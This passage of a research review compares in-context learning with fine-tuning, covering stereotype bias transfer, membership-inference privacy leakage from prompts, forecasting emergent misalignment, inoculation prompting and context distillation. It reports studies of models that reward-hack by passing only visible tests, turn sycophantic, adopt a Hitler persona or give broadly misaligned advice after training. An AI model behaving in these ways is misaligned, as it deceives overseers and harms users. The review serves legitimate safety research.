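Sivakumar and colleagues then gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 demonstrations, with answers that followed the stereotypes, contradicted them or mixed the two. The correlation never fell below 0.90, but the size of the bias changed. With 100 demonstrations, it was 30.6 points when the answers followed the stereotypes and 20.6 when they contradicted them. It fell to 15.1 when the contradicting demonstrations concentrated on the occupations where the model was most biased, though the correlation was still 0.91. The content of the demonstrations mattered much less in the earlier version of the study, which used at most 30.

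Blunt statements worked better than examples. When the prompt began with the reverse of each stereotype, such as "most flutists are men and most drummers are women", the correlation in Llama 3 8B turned negative (−0.47) and the bias dropped to 9.3 points. Saying "all" instead of "most" moved the correlation to −0.62 but raised the bias to 18.1 points, because the model now erred in the opposite direction. Falcon 40B responded less, and its correlation was still 0.87 with the "all" version. Ordinary requests to avoid stereotypes changed little in any of the models.

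The researchers also tested other kinds of bias with questions about age, religion and similar categories. They report correlations of at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socio-economic status, but only 0.42 for nationality. The age result is weaker evidence than a correlation that high would usually be, because it compares only two groups, old and not old, over five repetitions. With two groups, the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the same group scores higher both times.

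### Whether the regime caused the reversal

Sivakumar and colleagues present their result as contradicting the fine-tuning studies, but part of the contradiction comes from different standards for "transfer". They count any correlation from 0.40 to 0.70 as moderate transfer, so Steed and colleagues' original correlations of 0.43 and 0.59 would qualify. Steed and colleagues rejected the transfer hypothesis because changing the intrinsic bias did not change the outcome. Nobody has reported the equivalent experiment for prompts, and Sivakumar and colleagues state that they make no causal claim.

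The result also depends on how bias is measured. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) points out that the 2020 study of word embeddings often compared two different biases. One of its intrinsic tests measured whether the embeddings linked boys with mathematics and girls with the arts, while the task concerned doctors and secretaries. When Katô and Miyao took the words for the intrinsic test from the task's data, they found moderate to high correlations for some tasks and little or none for others. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) started with an intrinsic measure that correlated strongly with bias in a task, and the correlation vanished when the measure was calculated on a different dataset.

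Using a single measure, as Sivakumar and colleagues did, removes this problem but limits what a high correlation can show. Their intrinsic and prompted scores come from the same weights and sentences, with only the surrounding wording changed, so a high correlation mainly shows that the model's stereotypes are stable under rephrasing. Fine-tuned models face a harder test because both the weights and the task change.

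The best evidence against the regime as the cause is in Sivakumar and colleagues' paper. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, using the measure that had shown near-perfect transfer for prompts. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, and it also showed near-perfect transfer, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. But instruction data covers many tasks and probably contains little about who works as a nurse, so these results do not show that the stereotypes would survive training on 400,000 biographies.

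Fine-tuning for a single task can also preserve a bias. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models fine-tuned to summarise news short biographies in which they had replaced the names with ones from other countries. When they changed a French sprinter's name to Naoki Tsukahara, one model wrote that he was born in Tokyo. Such errors were most common for the nationalities the pre-trained model could most easily guess from a name, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 across two models and three training sets. Training only small added modules instead of all the weights cut the error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, and training only the last layer cut it to 4.6%, but the same nationalities remained the worst affected.

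The difference between this result and Steed and colleagues' may lie in the training data. A model fine-tuned on biographies labelled with occupations learns directly which words go with surgeons, and this can replace what it learned before. A model fine-tuned on news summaries rarely learns anything about names and nationalities, so the old association survives. A short prompt is like the news summaries, because three or even a hundred examples contain little that could replace a stereotype. If so, the outcome depends on how much information about the bias the adaptation data contains, and fine-tuning data usually contains more because there is more of it.

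Studies that reduce bias before fine-tuning also contradict the claim that nothing transfers. Steed and colleagues acknowledge that *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias in later tasks by first fine-tuning the model to remove it. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) found that reducing intrinsic gender bias in newer models, including Gemma and Phi, often came with fairer decisions, though the two did not change in proportion. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of the field that intrinsic tests can disagree with one another, and that a model's score can improve without its decisions changing.

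### What a clean comparison would vary

A clean test would need to use the same model, demonstrations and measure of bias for in-context learning and fine-tuning. It would also need to vary the model's starting bias, because a correlation alone cannot show whether a stereotype was already in the model or came from the new data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, has a suitable design. It pairs each of two pre-trained models with each of two instruction datasets to see whether a bias depends on the model or the data. Testing each pair once with the dataset in a prompt and once with it as training data would make eight combinations.

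For each occupation, a researcher could then fit

bias after = β × bias before + δ × bias in the demonstrations

Here β measures how much of the old stereotype remains, and δ measures how much the new examples affect the model. Suppose "nurse" starts at −40 and the demonstrations are at +20. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the result is −32 + 4 = −28, so the stereotype persists. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the result is −4 + 18 = +14, so the new examples have reversed it. Steed and colleagues used a regression of roughly this form, but only for fine-tuning. If β stayed higher for prompting than for fine-tuning with the same number of examples, the learning method would explain the earlier disagreement. If the two values matched, the explanation would be the amount of data and the choice of measure. Mackraz and colleagues planned to extend their work to LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the later version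 of the study still covers only prompting and existing instruction-tuned models.

### Private examples in a prompt and in training

Demonstrations can contain sensitive data, such as a company's customer records. In a membership inference attack, an outsider who can see a model's output probabilities tries to work out whether a particular record was among its examples. This can do harm even if the model never repeats the record, since being in a clinic's dataset may reveal an illness. The attack is possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen.

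*On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) compared this risk in prompted and fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 with roughly equal accuracy. Each prompt contained four examples, while fine-tuning used as many as were needed to match the prompted model, from 16 to 5,536. The table shows the share of true members that the attack identified when it was allowed to wrongly label 0.1% or 10% of non-members as members. Random guessing would identify 0.1% and 10% of true members.

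| Task | Training examples | Prompt, 0.1% false alarms | SFT, 0.1% false alarms | Prompt, 10% false alarms | SFT, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 512 | 22.2% | 0.1% | 66.1% | 10.5% |
| Sentence inference | 16 | 27.2% | 5.1% | 63.2% | 32.5% |
| Film reviews | 5,536 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 40.2% | 16.7% |
| Question types | 32 | 1.9% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 25.8% |

At the strict threshold, the prompt leaked at least five times as much as fine-tuning on every task. At the looser threshold, it leaked more on three of the four tasks, and on the fourth, question types, the two leaked about equally given the wide variation between runs. Both methods can leak membership, but at equal accuracy prompts usually leaked much more.

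Matching the methods on accuracy meant using different numbers of examples, which may account for much of the difference. Each example influences the model's answers far more when there are four than when there are 5,536. The fine-tuned models also leaked most, at both thresholds, on the task with only sixteen training examples. Duan and colleagues reduced leakage by averaging the answers of many prompts, each with its own four examples, which fits this explanation. With sixteen prompts, the attack did little better than guessing. Accuracy also improved, but every question then requires sixteen runs of the model.

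Their fine-tuning was also unusually restricted, training only the last layer and a new classification layer. This leaves less room to memorise individual records than LoRA across the whole model or full fine-tuning would. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, leaked less than the smallest, so the risk in current models may be lower. A company choosing between in-context learning and fine-tuning would need to test both on its own model with the same records.

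A comparison of the two methods would also have to consider how many people each one exposes. The prompt put four records at high risk, while fine-tuning for film reviews put thousands at a risk close to chance. However, a record is much easier to remove from a prompt than from trained weights.

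## Predicting and shaping fine-tuning with prompts

Prompts can be useful for fine-tuning even where in-context learning and fine-tuning give different results. Developers might be able to use a prompt to predict a dataset's effects before training on it, and adding a prompt to the training data can change what the model learns. So far, prompts have worked better for shaping training than for predicting its effects.

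### Samples of the training data in a prompt

The simplest way to predict how a fine-tuned model will answer an unrelated question is to put random samples of the training data in the original model's prompt and ask it the question. Researchers on an Anthropic fellowship call this a bad approximation for out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, because emergent misalignment (EM) and some subliminal learning appear after fine-tuning but not when the same data is only in the prompt. Their claim about EM holds for some models, such as Qwen2.5, but others do misbehave broadly after sixteen pieces of bad advice in a prompt.

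The fellows then trained a model to make the approximation better. For a pair of domains such as career advice and finance, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on slightly harmful career advice.
2. Ask the copy how much to invest and keep its answer, for instance to put everything into the stock market.
3. Put random examples of the career advice in the original model's prompt and ask it the same question.
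4. Train the original model to give the copy's answer.

After training on many such pairs, the model should respond to examples in its prompt as if it had been fine-tuned on them. The fellows used 100 advice domains, 50 to train this predictor and 50 to test it. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and the error was the typical gap between the predicted and actual scores. With Qwen3-4B, the predictor's error was smaller than the untrained model's. It was also smaller than that of baselines that shuffled real fine-tuning results across domain pairs, so that they reflected only one of the two domains.

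The method failed with a 0.5B model, but this is weak evidence against it. After fine-tuning, the model's answers depended almost entirely on the question, so the training data had almost no effect for the method to predict.

A 14B model also learned to predict harmless preferences. For example, it predicted that a model trained to name "artist" as its dream job would handle stress with creative activities, which a person could also guess. The fellows wanted to test surprising cases, but models of up to 14B did not reproduce the surprising generalisation seen in larger ones. The method therefore remains untested on surprising cases, where developers need it most. Training the predictor also requires a fine-tuned model for every training domain.

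### Asking for a forecast

A developer can instead show a model the training data and ask what training on it would do. Predicting the effect of training is a different task from learning in context. A model may refuse to give reckless advice and still predict correctly that training would make it reckless, or it may continue a reckless pattern without being able to predict what training would do.

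*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for such predictions. Its more than 5,000 questions combine 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. The team fine-tuned the models on the datasets and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, each with one misaligned option. A failure counts as having emerged if the model chooses that option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than harmless training data would cause. The team held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets for testing.

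The table gives each method's AUROC (called AUC in the grammar experiments) for distinguishing cases where the failure emerged from cases where it did not.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| The target model asked about itself | 0.45 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given four signals | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.80 |

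Target models scored below chance when asked about themselves. Chen and colleagues caution that the targets were weaker than the other forecasters, so the low scores may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge in particular.

The best method predicts a failure using a regression on four signals. For the first two, an auditor model searches the dataset and describes its faults, and another step scores how coherently these faults push towards the failure and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. The other two are how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the target model already chooses the misaligned option. The regression relies mostly on the dataset signals, especially breadth. The target model's behaviour before training is a poor predictor by itself, with an AUROC of 0.41.

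An AUROC of 0.80 is useful for ranking datasets, but the method was right only 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. The failure emerged in about 22% of the original test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well using the four signals, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast's.

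The benefit of acting on the forecasts is also uncertain. When the team used them to remove examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice test. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error.

None of these forecasters learns from the examples and then answers the test questions itself, so the benchmark does not show whether asking for a forecast works better than in-context learning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) comes closer to that comparison by measuring how fine-tuning on one trait changes others. Claude's forecasts of these changes correlated with the results at 0.21 to 0.35, lower than two reference predictors, one based on system prompts and the other on fine-tuning a different model. Observing a prompted model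 may therefore be more informative than asking for a forecast, though a system prompt that describes a trait differs from a set of demonstrations. Models asked to predict their own changes got the direction right 60% of the time.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach uses the original model's activations and needs no answer from it. The distance that Li and colleagues used to compare fine-tuned and prompted models can serve as a forecast. For a test question q and training data D, it is

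distance(q) = 1 − cos(h(q), μ_D)

Here h(q) is the model's activation at the end of the question and μ_D is its average activation on the training questions. The researchers tested 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm after fine-tuning averaged −0.73, close to the earlier figure for insecure code alone. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so questions with smaller distances were not simply riskier for any model.

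The correlation makes the method look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the layer that worked best for each model, which a developer could not know before training. For the three advice datasets, closer questions tended to be more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer.

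Adding a few random tokens to a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, but distance was almost unrelated to these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it requires training the model first. Distance can therefore help a developer choose which questions to test after training, but not predict whether the dataset will cause misalignment at all.

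A small training run may be a better basis for that forecast. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the spread of a persona to a new domain follows from how well the model learned it in the training domain:

probit(rate in the new domain) = a + b × probit(rate in the training domain)

The probit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the relation a straight line. For each pair of domains, full fine-tuning gave about the same slope across model families, sizes and common training settings. In an invented example with a = −1.5 and b = 1, a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in the training domain would give them about 7% of the time in the new one. If the training-domain rate were 84%, the new-domain rate would be about 31%. A developer could estimate the line on a cheap model and apply it to an expensive one.

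The line also means that changing the training settings generally cannot prevent the spread without weakening what the model learns in the training domain, although restricting training to the last three layers was an exception. If prompted models fell on the same line as fine-tuned ones, a few demonstrations could replace even the small training run.

### Inoculation prompting

Prompts can also change the outcome of training when developers add them to the training data. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Two papers with the same main title introduced the name in 2025. In one of them, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the aim of teaching only the capitals. The method has three steps:

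1. Put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question, and leave the answers unchanged.
2. Fine-tune the model as usual.
3. Remove the instruction and test the model on other questions.

Without the inoculating instruction in training, the model learned to answer in Spanish and in capitals. The model inoculated against Spanish answered in English, often in capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead produced Spanish answers with normal capitalization.

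The training loss suggests why this works. As with wrong labels, each token of an answer changes the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question. Then 1 − p is 0.99, and training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, 1 − p falls to 0.05, and the push is much weaker. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more likely, so the model still learns them. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

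A prompt that evokes nothing relevant should then have no effect, and they mostly found that it had none. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced EM from insecure code, from reward hacking and from strange tastes in art and music. An instruction of similar length and wording that did not mention faulty code had no such effect. In another experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". When they later trained it on Spanish text in capital letters, "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

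Inoculation can leave the narrow skill intact. The models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed, perhaps because it described broad malice rather than insecure code.

### Choosing a prompt before training

If inoculation works by making a trait less surprising, the prompts that best bring out the trait in the original model should also be the best inoculations. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They measured how much of the unwanted behaviour each candidate prompt produced before training, then trained a model with each prompt and measured how much of the behaviour remained once the prompt was removed.

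| Unwanted behaviour | Correlation between the two effects |
|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Harassing replies on Reddit | 0.69 |
| Code that passes only the visible test (Mixtral) | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong maths answer | 0.57 |

A prompt's effect in context predicts its effect in training fairly well. However, the candidate prompts included neutral and unrelated instructions, so part of each correlation reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. Choosing between relevant prompts is harder. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against sycophancy than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", and three prompts that produced a lot of sycophancy were poor inoculations.

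The exceptions include prompts that worked as inoculations despite having no visible effect in context. None of the candidate prompts made the base model Qwen 2 write code that passes only the visible test. Yet training with two of the four inoculation prompts left the model better at solving problems than before, even though every training answer was this kind of hack. One of the best inoculations for this model was a single example of such code rather than an instruction. The same kind of example also worked well for Mixtral, although it produced no hacking in that model before training.

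Wichers and colleagues suggest that Qwen 2 did not follow the instructions because it had no instruction tuning. That explains why the behaviour did not appear, but not why the prompts still worked as inoculations. A prompt may raise the probability of a hack from almost zero to a few per cent, which would affect the training loss but not show up in a small sample of answers. The belief-updating theory allows for such hidden changes, and measuring the model's log-probabilities could reveal them. Alternatively, the model may learn during training to associate the hacks with the prompt.

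Safety training can hide a prompt's effect too. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that common inoculation prompts often failed to produce either bad advice or broad misalignment before fine-tuning, perhaps because the models refused. Telling the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" produced them more successfully. A developer who tests prompts only by reading the model's answers may therefore discard some that would have worked during fine-tuning.

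### Inoculated traits that return

After inoculation, some prompts can still bring out the unwanted trait. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by training GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts described earlier, together with a special answer format. When the questions used that format, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data brought the rate close to zero in most runs without a system prompt. When that same sentence was the system prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some runs.

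The model has learned to associate the trait with a kind of prompt, largely regardless of the prompt's instructions. This resembles the finding that four or eight pieces of counter-evidence could strengthen a fine-tuned persona by repeating its format. In both cases, testing the fine-tuned model with an empty prompt gives too favourable a result.

Models give fewer misaligned replies under the inoculation prompt when the training answers are ones they would have given anyway. After training on false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies under that prompt 11.6% of the time if it had written the answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Training on self-written answers also reduced misaligned replies in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

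Developers can partly predict which prompts will bring a trait back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the strongest triggers are prompts with activations closest to those of the inoculation prompt, and similarity in activations is a better predictor than similarity in wording. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added the inoculation instruction to only part of the data. This lowered average leakage under prompts that did not ask for the trait in all 36 comparisons with ordinary inoculation, and 33 of the reductions were statistically significant. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a learned label that users cannot reproduce by typing. This worked against reward hacking but failed against sycophancy and harassment.

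### Distance from the default persona

Many developers fine-tune with a fixed system prompt, and the learned behaviour may or may not spread to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention a case at OpenAI in which creature metaphors rewarded under a "nerdy" persona spread until the chatbot brought up goblins in unsuitable conversations. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and more local personas tied to particular prompts. In this model, training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training under a distant prompt mainly changes a local persona.

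To test this, they trained 120 models, combining two base models, four behaviours (including mentions of goblins) and fifteen system prompts. They measured how narrowly each behaviour spread as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

They also measured how far each prompt moved the activations from the default before training. Greater distance correlated with narrower spread (average correlation 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B). How far a prompt moves the original model's activations therefore helps predict how training under that prompt will generalise.

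An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports the causal claim. They first used general web text to train Qwen3-4B to respond the same way under a "playful mentor" prompt as it does by default. When they then taught it reward hacking under that prompt, the narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

This explanation differs from the one based on surprise. A playful mentor has no obvious tendency to cheat on coding tests, so the prompt should not make hacking less surprising, yet it kept some of the hacking from spreading. Tan and colleagues' placebo instruction had no such benefit, perhaps because it left the model close to its default. Both explanations may be right, since an inoculation prompt could work partly through what it asks for and partly through how unusual a character it sets up. Training with prompts that are equally distant from the default but differ in their relevance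 to hacking would separate the two effects.

Zhao and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method that penalises any change in the model's answers under the default prompt. They taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". With the penalty, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed at around 60%. In reinforcement learning on coding problems, where the model trains on rewards for its own answers, the penalty cut reward hacking under the training prompt from 49.8% to 0.2%. With inoculation prompting, the rate was still 42.7%, so a method's success in supervised fine-tuning is weak evidence that it will work in other kinds of training.

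### Good advice in the wrong context

Inoculation requires knowing which behaviour to prevent, and sometimes nothing in the training data looks wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on advice that was appropriate in its setting, such as keeping research data so that others can check the results. The models then recommended keeping data in situations where doing so would violate users' privacy. They call this "context confusion", meaning that behaviour appropriate in one setting transfers to another where it does harm.

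Training on 1,000 examples raised the rate of misaligned answers about privacy from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, depending on the model. Training on the selection of farm animals by sex raised the rate of misaligned answers about human gender equality from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Scores on standard tests of broad misalignment changed little.

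Including up to 32 aligned demonstrations from the affected domain in the prompt almost eliminated the problem, except for gender equality in Llama-3-8B. A general instruction to consider the context had mixed results. In training, adding 4,000 general safety examples did not fix the privacy problem, but adding 50 good answers about privacy did. Specific examples therefore worked better than general guidance in both in-context learning and fine-tuning, but the developer has to know which domain is affected to provide them.

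This seems to happen because the original model represents the two kinds of question similarly, so training shifts both in the same direction. When Bakman and colleagues reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. Li and colleagues' distance measure might therefore help identify the affected domains before training. To test whether in-context learning can also identify them, researchers could put the research-data examples in the original model's prompt and ask it about privacy.

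### Training a prompt into the weights

Inoculation shows the model a prompt during training so that the prompt's effect will be absent later. Context distillation does the reverse, training a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it as a way to save space in the context window. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would teach the model to write similar text, not how to respond after reading it.

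Let C be the prompt, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(y | C, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. For each possible next token, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of the first probability's ratio to the second, then adds up the results. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", and the model chooses "Sorry" with probability 0.9 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. It reaches zero when the model without the prompt also gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9.

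Distillation can also carry the effect of demonstrations into the weights. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) found that distillation did 9% better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples at turning questions into database queries. The same examples can therefore affect the weights differently depending on whether the model trains on them directly or on the responses it gives when prompted with them. Lampinen and colleagues relied on a similar difference when they added a prompted model's inferences to the fine-tuning data. Snell and colleagues could also use several rounds of distillation to teach the model more examples than fit in one prompt.

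In a newer version, described in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model being trained writes its own answers without seeing the prompt, and training then moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher that can see the prompt. This trains the model on the kind of answer it will produce in use.

Distillation could help explain why a prompt and a training set have different effects. A researcher could put bad advice in a prompt, distil the model's responses into its weights, and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same advice. Both models would then have changed weights and an empty prompt, so if only the distilled model stayed safe, the difference would come from what each model learned from the advice.

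Even after successful distillation, the prompt and the training are not interchangeable. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that giving a distilled model its original prompt again can make it perform worse than with no prompt. If the effects of training and prompting add up, as Berczi and colleagues propose for personas, the model may be getting the same effect twice. A company that distils its safety instructions into a model and also keeps them in the system prompt as a precaution would need to test the distilled model with that prompt.
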